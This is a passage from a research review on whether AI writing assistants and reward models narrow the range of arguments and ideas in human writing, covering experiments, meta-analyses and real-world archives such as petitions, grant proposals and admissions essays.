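Kim and colleagues suspected that training rewards common arguments, so they tested six automated evaluators. Two reward models and a judge of argument quality favoured common arguments in human essays. The other three evaluators were two language models that chose the better of two essays and a reward model for creative writing.

Those two language models also favoured human essays whose main argument another writer had made, in 64% and 70% of the 102 debates. The creative-writing model had the same preference, but it was not significant. All six evaluators gave similar results when models wrote the essays.

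The researchers then paired human and model essays that made equivalent main arguments. The two general reward models scored the model essays higher in every debate, and the evaluator of argument quality did so in 96% of debates. The creative-writing model scored neither group consistently higher. When the researchers compared only one-sentence statements of the main arguments, most evaluators still scored the models' statements higher, even after the human ones were paraphrased. Preference tuning with rewards like these could therefore push a model towards common arguments and the way models already develop them.

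These results show an incentive but do not establish that it caused the gap. The percentages count debates in which common arguments won more often than not, while the tuning formula depends on the size of the reward difference. The researchers did not train a model on these rewards, and the five developers may use different ones.

The comparison also has no base model, so it cannot separate the effects of preference tuning from those of supervised fine-tuning, which accounted for much of the lost variety in Olmo 3. A simpler possible explanation is that models repeat whatever is most common in their pretraining text. In a preliminary analysis of metaphors, however, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency in that text alone could not predict which metaphor a model would favour.

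### Other comparisons of human and model text

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) avoids two of the problems with the debate archives, because it used ordinary professional work and removed poor answers. The researchers collected 3,021 comments that 61 experienced teachers had written on students' essays, and 1,477 practice problems from a mathematics curriculum. Six models commented on the same essays and wrote problems for the same curriculum units. The researchers discarded human and model texts that were unclear, inaccurate or irrelevant, then compared equal numbers of each.

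On average, the models' comments were 27% to 50% more similar in meaning to one another than the teachers' comments were. When the researchers replaced quotations and suggested wording with placeholders, the gap grew to between 48% and 59%, so these details accounted for more of the apparent variety in the models' comments than in the teachers'. The models also used a narrower range of teaching approaches. Requests for mechanical fixes, such as correcting a spelling, made up nearly half of the teachers' comments and an even larger share of the models'. The models' comments less often prompted students to do things like connect ideas or judge whether a passage worked.

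Tan and colleagues tried prompts that asked for varied answers and also fine-tuned two small models on the human examples. Both methods mostly varied the surface of the text without broadening the kinds of work students had to do. Fine-tuning on human examples worked better for survey answers in experiments by Skobelev and colleagues. A firm that trains an assistant on its old memos should therefore check whether the assistant's arguments vary, since more varied wording would not show that the training had worked.

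The effect also appears in personal writing. Moon and colleagues ran three preregistered studies on 2,200 college admissions essays. Each added human essay contributed more new ideas than each added GPT-4 essay, and the difference persisted when the researchers changed the prompt and the sampling settings. Applicants write about their own lives, so each has material that a model lacks. Lawyers reading the same clause share the same material, so the difference may be smaller for them.

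In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) studied repetition within a debate. Four models debated 71 motions in six languages, and a fifth model extracted the arguments from each turn. Lai used three embedding models to measure how similar each argument was to the closest earlier one in the same debate. Only Chinese had consistently higher similarity than English, by about 0.05. Instructing the models to add something new reduced similarity in every language but did not significantly narrow the gap between Chinese and English.

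Most of that gap may come from the measure. With one embedding model, the gap fell from 0.047 to 0.009 when Lai translated the Chinese debates into English before scoring them. The scores also correlated at only about 0.2 with human judgements of repetition, partly because a rebuttal has to return to the argument it answers. The study had no human debates for comparison. It is therefore more useful as a warning about measurement. A firm with offices in several countries would need a check like this one before comparing their semantic scores across languages.

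The evidence most favourable to models concerns facts. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, sent 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics to 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. They split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated a version of the effective number that gives more weight to rare claims. Diversity rose with newer releases in every model family except Qwen, with especially large gains for Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Larger models produced less diverse claims than smaller ones.

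Every model still produced fewer distinct claims than a simple web search. The first 40 Google results for a topic had an average diversity score of 3,110, about 19% higher than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. Wright and colleagues consider this gap a minimum because they sampled the search results less completely. The gap is far smaller than the one in main arguments between people and models, but the two results are compatible because two essays can cite different facts for the same argument, and 200 different requests should produce more variety than one request repeated.

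Models given retrieved web pages scored about 70% higher than models without them. The gain was larger for topics from countries where the search results were more diverse. Legal assistants often search a database of cases before they answer, which may widen the range of authorities they cite. Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit could disappear if AI-generated text comes to dominate the sources. A firm could create the same problem on a smaller scale by letting its assistant search memos that the assistant helped to write.

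## Experiments with people who write or think up ideas with a model

A model that offers a narrow range of arguments will narrow the range in a firm's memos only if the lawyers keep what it suggests. Padmakumar and He's experiment on argumentative essays comes closest to testing the role of preference tuning.

The participants were native English speakers with experience in writing or copyediting. In each session, a writer produced three essays of about 300 words, each on a different question, such as which things students learn at school are most important. The writer worked alone on one essay, with the base model GPT-3 on another and with InstructGPT on the third. When the writer pressed a key, the model offered five ways to continue the text, and the writer could accept one, edit it or ignore them all. This produced 300 essays, ten per question in each condition. The software logged every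 keystroke, so the researchers knew whether the person or the model had written each character.

With either model, the writers accepted a suggestion around 70% of the time, and the model wrote about a third of the final text. To find out whether the models contributed points or only phrasing, the researchers had a language model summarize each essay in about seven key points. In a typical essay, around 40% of the points came from sentences that the writing model had mostly written.

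The researchers then grouped key points with overlapping wording and counted the groups, using several thresholds for a match.

| Measure | Alone | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct key points, strictest matching | 98.2% | 97.1% | 95.0% |
| Distinct key points, loosest matching | 54.3% | 51.4% | 49.4% |
| Average similarity of key points between essays | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |

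Writing with the tuned model lowered the share of distinct key points by 3% to 9%, depending on the threshold. This effect is small compared with the gap Kim and colleagues found between the main arguments of people and models, partly because people still wrote two thirds of each essay. It may also be small because the measure matches wording, so it can count paraphrases of the same argument as distinct points.

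The base model had no significant effect on how alike people wrote, even though it contributed slightly more text than the tuned one. The experiment needed this comparison to separate the effect of tuning from the effect of having any help, since people might write more alike simply because they save effort or read suggestions as they go. The base model's suggestions were also more varied, with an average similarity of 0.11 among the five continuations it offered at a time, compared with 0.20 for InstructGPT.

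Writers' own key points were about as varied with either model, and the extra similarity came from the points that InstructGPT supplied. So within a single session, the tuned model seems to have narrowed the essays by replacing part of each writer's text, without changing what the writer thought of unaided.

InstructGPT was trained with both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered. This is a serious gap, given the results for Olmo 3.

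### Essays that stop taking a side

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 45 to write without a model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 generated less than 40% of their text with it, including 12 who refused to let it generate any. The researchers classed the other 27 as heavy users.

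A language model labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' would have been. Heavy users also relied more on statistics and expert opinion, and less on personal experience, than people who wrote alone. Light users' essays were similar in meaning to those written alone.

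Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than the control group found theirs, but they were about as satisfied with the result. A firm that asked its lawyers whether they liked their assistant would probably miss this kind of change.

Abdulhai and colleagues randomised who had access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would remove this bias, but it would understate the effect of heavy use because the 55 include people who barely used the model. The finding is still plausible, because Kim and colleagues found that models writing alone take strong positions less often than people do.

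A neutral memo, which sets out both readings of the wind clause and chooses neither, contains more arguments than one that defends a single reading. But if most of the forty memos are neutral, fewer of the firm's lawyers will have worked out the strongest case for either reading.

### Revising a finished draft

A lawyer might write a memo herself and use the assistant only to edit it. To test this kind of use, Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised the draft after getting feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from revising the essay generally to correcting only the grammar, so that they could compare each model's revision with the student's own.

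As measured by embeddings, the students' revisions changed the meaning of their essays slightly and in many different directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and mostly in the same direction. The essays revised by models ended up close together, in a region of the embedding space that no human essay occupied. The shift was smaller but still present when the researchers asked for minimal or grammatical edits.

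Some of this shift probably reflects style. In general revisions the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used many more adjectives, and embeddings respond to changes like these. The individual edits are therefore more informative. One student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also dropped the word "perhaps" and added that America should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The new reason reverses the old one and no longer supports the conclusion.

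The researchers say that writers' conclusions changed often, but they illustrate this with examples, so the rate is uncertain. The examples are compatible with Sourati and colleagues' finding that models kept the gist of most texts they polished, since an edit can reverse one reason and leave the gist intact. A lawyer who uses an assistant only for grammar should still compare the edited text with the original line by line.

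The instructions also affect which features of a text converge. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had GPT-5 mini revise 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the American electoral college. It revised each essay three times: once to improve it, once to strengthen its argument and add counterarguments, and once to rewrite it in the model's own way. The model also wrote 1,375 essays alone, which brought the total, including the originals, to 6,875. GPT-5 scored each essay on several features, and the researchers measured how widely the scores varied.

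The table shows how each kind of revision changed the variance of the scores, compared with the original essays.

| Feature | Improve | Strengthen argument | Rewrite freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion between and within paragraphs | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
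| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

Much of the convergence in cohesion came from improving weak essays. Under the simple instruction to improve, the least cohesive third of the essays rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, and the most cohesive third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. A firm would lose nothing if its badly organised memos became as clear as its best ones. The convergence in structure is less welcome, because the average score of the 34 essays with the most original structures fell from 2.86 to 2.05, while that of the least original ones rose.

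The scores rate how many viewpoints one essay covers and how well it combines them, so the rows with positive numbers cannot show that revision widened the range of viewpoints across essays. Suppose an assistant adds the same counterargument to twenty of a firm's forty memos, each of which had one viewpoint. The scores spread out because half of the memos now cover two viewpoints, but the firm has gained at most one argument. Forty memos could also each defend a different reading and all receive the same score.

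The more specific instruction made the arguments in some essays much deeper than in others, but the researchers did not check whether the essays gained different reasons or the same ones. The students also did not decide which changes to keep. Variety might be greater if students rejected half of the model's suggestions, or smaller if they asked for several rounds of revision.

### Consultants' ideas and the 41% figure

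Experiments on ideas have similarly found better individual work but less variety overall. In an early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024) let some short-story writers use ideas from a model. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative than those written without the model's ideas, but the stories were also more alike. The largest test with professionals involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at that level.

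*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), describes the experiment. The consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an introduction to writing prompts. About half of them, 385 people, spent 90 minutes developing a new shoe for a fictional company. They answered 18 questions, which included describing a product, segmenting the market and writing an inspiring memo to employees.

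The result on diversity concerns only the first question, which asked for at least ten ideas for a shoe aimed at a neglected market or sport. The researchers used Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, an embedding model, to measure how similar the consultants' answers were. Consultants who used GPT-4 gave better answers, but their answers varied markedly less.

Boston Consulting Group's article about the experiment reported a 41% loss of diversity, and many later accounts repeat the figure. The working paper's results section gives no percentage. The figure is based on semantic similarity, so it does not mean that the consultants had 41% fewer ideas. Such percentages also depend on whether they describe similarity or distance. For example, if average similarity rises from 0.60 to 0.76, similarity increases by 27% but semantic distance falls by 40%.

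The measure may also have picked up similarities in wording and layout as well as in ideas. Each answer was a list of ten or more ideas, and GPT-4 tends to phrase and arrange its lists in similar ways. If a consultant pasted in such a list, her answer would have looked more like her colleagues' answers even if her ideas for shoes were different.

The later journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports that GPT-4 raised the quality of answers on the shoe task by 30%, or by 34% for consultants who also had the introduction to prompts. It omits the working paper's paragraph on reduced variability from its account of that task, and its abstract does not mention diversity. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 improved consultants' answers, but it is weaker evidence about how much variety those answers lost, and the 41% figure is not a sound basis for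 forecasting the effect on a firm's legal memos.

The experiment suggests that professionals might accept a model's text, even when they could improve it, because copying is rewarded. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that an introduction to prompting led consultants to copy more of GPT-4's output, and that those who copied more tended to get higher grades. The firm also gave its best performers recognition that could affect their careers, so consultants had a good reason to copy and no reason to make their answers differ from one another's.

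The remaining consultants worked on a business case in which they had to recommend one of a company's brands for growth. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction to prompts. Graders still gave higher marks to the recommendations written with GPT-4, including the wrong ones.

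Here the AI made the consultants' conclusions more varied. Assuming everyone who was wrong chose the same brand, the effective number of answers was 1.4 among those without AI and 1.9 among those with GPT-4 and the introduction. A firm that tracked diversity without checking quality would have counted the extra mistakes as an improvement.

### What AI-written peer reviews criticise

Professionals may be more careful when their reputation is at stake. Abdulhai and colleagues studied such a case in peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. The conference forbids AI-generated reviews, and senior colleagues can see who wrote each one. A detection tool still classified 21% of about 75,000 reviews as AI-generated.

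The researchers selected around 9,000 papers that each had one fully human review and one fully AI-generated review, then had a language model list the strengths and weaknesses in each review. Because both kinds of review covered the same papers, differences between the papers cannot explain the results. The average score was 4.43 in the AI-generated reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. The researchers describe the gap as a full point in their abstract, but these averages differ by only 0.3.

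The reviews also differed in what they discussed. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on its relevance. The AI-generated reviews were more than twice as likely to discuss reproducibility and 84% more likely to discuss whether a method would work at a larger scale.

This is a change in which arguments reviewers make, but not necessarily a drop in how many they make. A conference that receives both kinds of review could see a wider range of criticisms than before. If AI-generated reviews replaced the human ones, criticisms of clarity would become less common, even if the total number of different criticisms stayed the same. A measure of coverage could detect this decline.

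The comparison has two weaknesses. Reviewers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been less engaged or less expert, so they might have made different criticisms even without it. The detection tool may also have wrongly flagged human reviews that read like a model's, which would make the two groups look more different than they are.

### Rewarding originality

Most of these participants had little to gain from being different. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) tested whether rewarding originality would change the result. In one study, 200 people wrote a short story, and in a second, 400 people wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of the participants in each study had to consult GPT-5 mini at least once but could ignore what it wrote, and the rest wrote unaided. Within each of these groups, half competed for bonuses for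 the most original texts, and the other half could earn a bonus by meeting a quality standard.

The AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than the unaided ones in 19 of 28 tests based on embeddings. But participants undid much of the model's uniformity. The model's first complete drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the texts participants submitted. Many of the model's stories began with the narrator waking up, and participants revised them, asked for changes or wrote over them.

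Among people with AI, the reward for originality made the camera pitches more varied on six of seven semantic measures. The effect on the short stories was mostly in the same direction but not statistically significant, perhaps because that study was smaller. Even with the reward, AI users' texts were less varied than those of people writing alone in both studies.

The reward seems to have worked mainly by changing how much of the model's text people kept. In the median camera pitch, 87% of three-word phrases came from the model when Jo and Raghavan rewarded quality, and 67% when they rewarded originality. In the story study, people competing on originality spent up to 50% longer writing prompts, without a matching gain in variety. Stories by participants who kept little of the model's text were about as varied as those written without AI.

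This supports Padmakumar and He's finding that the similarity comes from the text the model supplies. The evidence is only suggestive, because participants chose how much of that text to keep, and those with strong ideas of their own may have kept less. Experience with AI did not seem to help, since people who had used it more tended to keep more of its text.

The texts written under a reward for originality scored somewhat lower on technical quality. Lawyers' incentives are also closer to those in the quality condition, because a partner judges whether a memo is sound and rarely whether it differs from other lawyers' memos. A firm could give credit for an arguable reading that colleagues had missed. If it rewarded difference alone, it would probably get far-fetched readings as well.

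This experiment and the one with consultants both confirm that people who write with newer assistants produce more similar work. Neither included a base model, so they cannot show whether preference tuning is the cause.

### Giving people different ideas to start from

An institution could also vary what the model gives each person. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation*, adapted Doshi and Hauser's story experiment by generating the plot ideas with ten AI personas that differed in traits such as cultural background and favourite genre. Stories based on these ideas were about as varied as stories people wrote without AI.

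The method depends on different writers receiving different ideas, so a firm should give each lawyer a different reading to start from, not the same list. It should also check that the personas produce different arguments, because Kim and colleagues found that models repeated many of the same reasons even when given profiles of different writers.

Ideas from a model can even make a group's ideas more varied. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which more than 800 people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing a few examples. The examples came from earlier participants, from ChatGPT or from both. When many of them came from ChatGPT, the group's ideas became more varied over time, although individual ideas were no more creative.

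The participants in that experiment had to come up with their own answers, with no draft to accept or edit. The model's ideas added to a pool that people were already drawing on. This is much closer to lawyers writing unaided after their firm circulates a model's less obvious readings than to a lawyer asking for a memo and revising it. The first approach might be a safer way to use an assistant on a disputed clause.

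### How large the effect is on average

Two reviews combine the results of many experiments. For the first, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, collected 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working alone, with 61 separate results between them. A conference paper on the same studies, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as d = 0.334. This is the difference between the groups, divided by how much the scores vary within a group:

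d = (average similarity with AI − average similarity without AI) / standard deviation

If the scores are normally distributed, a d of 0.334 means that a random text written with AI has about a 59% chance of resembling the other texts in its group more than a random unaided text resembles the others in its own group. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

The second review, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a much larger effect. It analysed 28 studies with 8,214 participants and estimated that working with AI reduced the diversity of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations. By the same calculation, the chance is about 73%.

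Task differences probably explain part of the gap. The larger estimate concerns ideas, while de Rooij and Biskjaer also included writing and visual art. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer found the strongest effect when people had to generate ideas for a defined problem, such as improving public transport. The effect was weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paper clip. That may also help explain why Ashkinaze and colleagues, who used an open-ended exercise, did not find narrowing.

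The reviews also cover different periods and kinds of evidence. de Rooij and Biskjaer searched for studies published up to early 2026, while Holzner and colleagues published their review in May 2025. The later review included comparisons of essays and artworks made before and after AI tools became common, and the effect was small in these comparisons. Only some of the 28 studies in the earlier review are relevant to diversity, because it also asked how creative AI is by itself and how much it improves people's creativity.

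The way researchers score similarity can also change d. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, average similarity was about 0.012 higher with the tuned model than without a model. If the scores of individual essays had a standard deviation of 0.04, d would be 0.3, but if the standard deviation were 0.015, d would be 0.8. Scoring each text by its average similarity to all the others tends to reduce the spread of scores, which makes d larger.

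The smaller average may be too low for the wind clause, because interpreting a clause is a defined problem with a limited set of plausible answers. But both reviews cover creative work, and many of the studies used embeddings, so a firm cannot use either estimate to work out what share of its arguments it would lose.

### After people stop using the model

Some of the studies that de Rooij and Biskjaer reviewed gave participants a new creative task after they had finished working with AI. These participants' later work still tended to be more alike than that of people who had not used AI. Dolan reports that this result comes from a small group of studies and that the researchers consider it preliminary. If it holds, a firm might not be able to reverse the narrowing just by withdrawing its assistant.

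The researchers compare the effect to fixation, the familiar finding in psychology that seeing an example makes it harder to think of alternatives. When many people use the same model, they see similar examples at about the same time. A lawyer who has read an assistant's argument about an unbroken chain of causes might look for the same kind of argument in the next policy, even when she works without the assistant.

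Padmakumar and He found no sign of this within a single session, since the points writers contributed themselves were no more alike with the tuned model than with the base model. They caution that repeated use might have a different effect. Their writers also received suggestions a sentence or so at a time, which may influence writers less than a complete argument would.

An effect that persists when lawyers stop using the assistant would not amount to entrenchment if it faded after a few weeks. A firm's range of arguments could also stay narrow after its lawyers had recovered, if they kept working from templates written with the assistant. To separate these possibilities, a firm that takes the assistant away from some randomly chosen lawyers could wait several months and then have everyone write an unaided memo. The memo should be about a clause none of them has seen before, because they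 might remember the assistant's readings of a familiar one. Repeating the exercise a month later with another new clause, and without templates, would show whether any difference between the groups was fading.

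## Changes in real documents since ChatGPT

People in experiments usually spend an hour or two on an invented task, whereas petitions, grant proposals and admissions essays matter to the people who write them. Archives of these documents also include examples from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Researchers who use the archives usually estimate how much of the text a model wrote and measure how similar the documents are. They compare documents from before and after the release, or by heavy and light users, and try to rule out other causes, such as a change in who was writing or what they wrote about.

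### Estimating how much of a text a model wrote

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram, a detector that classifies whole documents, on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1% as at least partly AI-generated. They also tested opinion pieces from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Pangram flagged 4.5% of these, compared with 0.7% of news articles the same papers published over the same period.

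False alarms make up a larger share of flagged texts when AI text is rare. In an independent test, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.08% of human texts. At that rate, errors would make up less than 1% of the flagged articles across all the newspapers, but about a ninth of the flagged news articles in the three national papers. When Russell and colleagues ran a second detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles, its results matched 98.4% of Pangram's "human" labels but 78.4% of its "AI-generated" ones. They think the two detectors treat mixed texts differently.

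About nine in ten of the opinion pieces that Pangram flagged between 2022 and 2025 were labeled as a mix of human and AI text. The label does not distinguish pieces in which a model corrected the columnist's grammar from pieces in which it supplied her argument. The study measured how common AI text was, but not whether the opinion pages contained fewer arguments. Since 4.5% of pieces were flagged, AI-written text could not have narrowed the range of arguments on these pages much by 2025, unless the detector missed most of it.

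Other researchers estimate the share of AI-modified sentences from word frequencies, as Liang (2025) did for scientific papers. They count how often each word appears in texts from before ChatGPT, have a model rewrite those texts, and count again. Suppose "underscore" appears in 2% of the original sentences and 12% of the rewritten ones. If it appears in 4% of sentences written in 2025, a model probably modified about a fifth of them:

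Share modified = (4% − 2%) / (12% − 2%) = 20%

The full method combines many words and finds the share of AI-modified text that makes the observed sentences most probable. It works best on large collections, because a ten-sentence abstract contains few telltale words. The estimate also depends on which model rewrote the text. Scientists who never use AI may still pick up its vocabulary from colleagues. The method also finds almost no trace of AI when a scientist takes her whole idea from a model but writes it up herself.

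Detectors can also make AI-assisted documents look more alike than they are. They flag texts that share features typical of models, and such texts tend to score as similar. A researcher who compared flagged memos with the rest might therefore find that the flagged ones were more alike even if no lawyer had used a model. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing people who had access to an AI tool with people who did not.

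### Petitions before and after a drafting tool

In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. People in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before people in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used the delay to estimate the tool's effect:

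Effect = change in the countries with the tool − change in Australia

The subtraction removes anything that affected all four countries equally, including the general spread of ChatGPT. It assumes that petitions in the four countries would otherwise have followed the same trend, as they had before the tool appeared.

Access to the tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 0.056, or 23% of the earlier average of 0.240. The same change is a 7% fall in semantic distance, from 0.760 to 0.704. The researchers estimate that over half of the petitions written with access were AI-generated, so the effect on those petitions was probably larger.

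An influx of new writers does not seem to explain the changes. The number of people writing petitions stayed close to what earlier trends predicted. The researchers also followed people who wrote more than one petition. Second petitions were 39% longer than first ones among people who gained access between the two, compared with 6% longer among people who had access for neither. This check covered features such as length and readers' responses, so it supports the result on similarity only indirectly.

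This is the strongest evidence that a writing tool makes real documents more alike, but we can learn little from it about arguments. Most petitions concern different causes, and a petition about a library and one about a road junction can become more alike without either writer dropping a reason. Some of the added similarity may also be stylistic. The median petition grew by about 54 words, or 49%, with more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences. Verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became more common in titles. Petitions written with access to the tool also tended to have less specific titles, which is closer to a change in substance. Kim and colleagues found a similar lack of specific cases and measures in essays that models wrote alone.

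Independent raters thought the petitions written with access to the AI tool were better written and more persuasive, but these petitions were no more likely to attract a comment or ten signatures. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the tool may not have improved the substance, that readers may have suspected AI, or that writers may have done less to promote petitions they had not really written.

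Everyone who used the tool got the same model with the same hidden instructions. Lawyers at a firm that builds its own drafting assistant would be in a similar position, but lawyers who each use a chatbot in their own way might converge less. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the model's training from that of the instructions.

### Grant proposals by the same investigators

Grant proposals are more like legal memos than petitions are, because they have to persuade expert reviewers that a project deserves money. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and National Institutes of Health (NIH). It is the best available study of professionals making a case in their own work.

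Most research on grants covers only funded projects, because unfunded proposals are confidential. Two large universities shared every proposal they had submitted with a start date from 2021 to 2025, about 1,600 to NSF and 4,100 to NIH. The researchers added the public abstracts of all awards from the same years, about 57,000 from NSF and 74,000 from NIH.

One study estimated AI use in grant abstracts from word frequencies. To do this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 reduce 6,000 award abstracts from 2021 for each agency to bullet points and then expand them again. Estimated AI use rose sharply from 2023. Among grants starting in 2023 or later, the estimates formed two clusters, one near zero and the other around 10% to 15% of sentences.

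To measure distinctiveness, the researchers computed each abstract's average semantic distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before. They then ranked the abstracts within each year from 0 to 100. Finally, they fitted this equation:

Distinctiveness = β × AI share + δ × log(funding) + year + field + investigator

The last term gives each investigator a personal baseline, so β is estimated only from differences among the same person's grants. A tendency for cautious scientists to use AI more could not produce the result by itself.

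At both agencies, submitted proposals and funded awards with more AI use tended to be less distinctive. The table compares grants at the 25th and 75th percentiles of AI use.

| Outcome | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness rank of awards | about 5 points lower | about 4 points lower |
| Chance that a proposal gets funding | no clear difference | about 4 percentage points higher |
| Publications in the first one to two years | no clear difference | about 5% more |

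These shifts in distinctiveness are modest. An NSF award that would have ranked 50th out of 100 would rank about 45th. Most of the extra NIH publications were not among the most highly cited.

A shift towards recently funded work might reflect only a shared style. To test this, Qian and colleagues compared the 2021 abstracts with versions rewritten by GPT-3.5, which changed the language but not the science. On average, the two sets were almost equally distinct from the 2020 awards, which suggests that AI-assisted proposals differ in substance and not just in wording.

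The test would not detect rewritten abstracts moving closer to one another if they stayed equally far from the human abstracts of 2020. Abdulhai and colleagues found a similar pattern when models revised student essays. By 2024, some of the previous year's awards were partly AI-written, so a shared style could have brought new proposals closer to them. Repeating the test against a partly rewritten set of awards would show how large this effect is.

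The result also depends on the detector. When the researchers rebuilt it with Claude and Llama, the results were broadly similar, but with Gemini the link between AI use and distinctiveness was not statistically significant. They point out that the Gemini model came out after many of the proposals, and that most scientists were using ChatGPT at the time.

Systematic errors in the estimates of AI use could create a false link between AI use and low distinctiveness, although random errors would tend to hide a real link. If an investigator writes a routine proposal in stock phrases that models also favour, the estimate of AI use will be higher and the proposal will also be closer to past awards. Removing 139 promotional words barely changed the estimates, but other stock phrases could still inflate them. A researcher could check this by running the detector on proposals from before ChatGPT.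 If higher estimates went with low distinctiveness then too, the detector would be responding to conventional writing.

Qian and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shift. Their method controls for fixed differences between investigators but not for an investigator's choices from one proposal to the next. An investigator might write an unusual proposal herself, then choose a safe follow-up project before using a model to draft it. The reason for the higher chance of funding at NIH is also unclear. Reviewers may have rewarded clearer writing, or investigators may have used AI more for projects that NIH was likely to fund anyway.

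If AI use does make NIH proposals both more conventional and more successful, the range of funded projects could narrow more than the range of submitted ones. Applicants who study past awards would then have more conventional examples to follow, which could help the narrowing persist. The study covers too few years to test this.

### Whether substance converges or only style

In the largest study to look for convergence in ideas, Moon and colleagues compared admissions essays by 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. They measured the variety of words, the variety of ideas among sentences within each essay, and the distinctiveness of whole essays. After the release, words became more varied, but ideas became less varied within essays and less distinct from one essay to another.

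Three controlled experiments, whose participants included some applicants from the same data, produced the same pattern when people used AI. Human essays with more varied words also tend to have more varied ideas, but that link was weaker or reversed in model writing. As a result, readers who judged creativity by vocabulary rated the newer essays as more creative, even when they considered many essays together. A partner who read all forty memos in one sitting might make the same mistake.

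The comparison across years relies on ChatGPT's release date, not on data about who used it. *Impersonal Statements*, an earlier version based on more than 160,000 essays, reports checks that ruled out existing trends and the effects of the pandemic. Essay questions may also have changed. After the Supreme Court's ruling on race in admissions, Johns Hopkins began asking applicants how part of their background had shaped them (Fortune, 2023). If any of the four universities in the study did the same, essays could have become more alike in theme without AI, a problem the controlled experiments don't have.

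*LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, another earlier version, reports especially large shifts among applicants from racial and linguistic minorities. These applicants may have used AI more, or AI may have changed their essays more. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) suggests that students without a tutor or essay coach may use AI more because it can take the place of one.

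Sourati and colleagues seem to disagree about substance. Their study in *Nature Human Behaviour* covers more than 880,000 texts, and a Nature Asia press notice, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), describes writing styles becoming more similar while the overall meaning stays the same. But the study's two best-known results, the 21% to 50% fall in the variance of writing complexity and the preserved meaning, come from the test in which models polished older texts. Even in that test, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111 when Llama 3 corrected only syntax and grammar in research abstracts, though the change was not statistically significant.

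The same study also tracked 80,238 computer science abstracts, 318,490 Reddit stories and 379,583 articles from the local news site Patch over several years. In all three, the variance of writing complexity fell after ChatGPT's release. Among the abstracts, the decline became almost three times as steep, and AI use helped to predict the variance up to five months later.

The evidence from the other two sources is weaker. For the Reddit stories, the best-fitting model allowed for delays of up to 20 months, but the data ended only 24 months after ChatGPT appeared. At Patch, AI use did not significantly predict the variance. Much of the fall in variance came as soon as ChatGPT was released, before many reporters could have been using it, so something else may have caused the fall.

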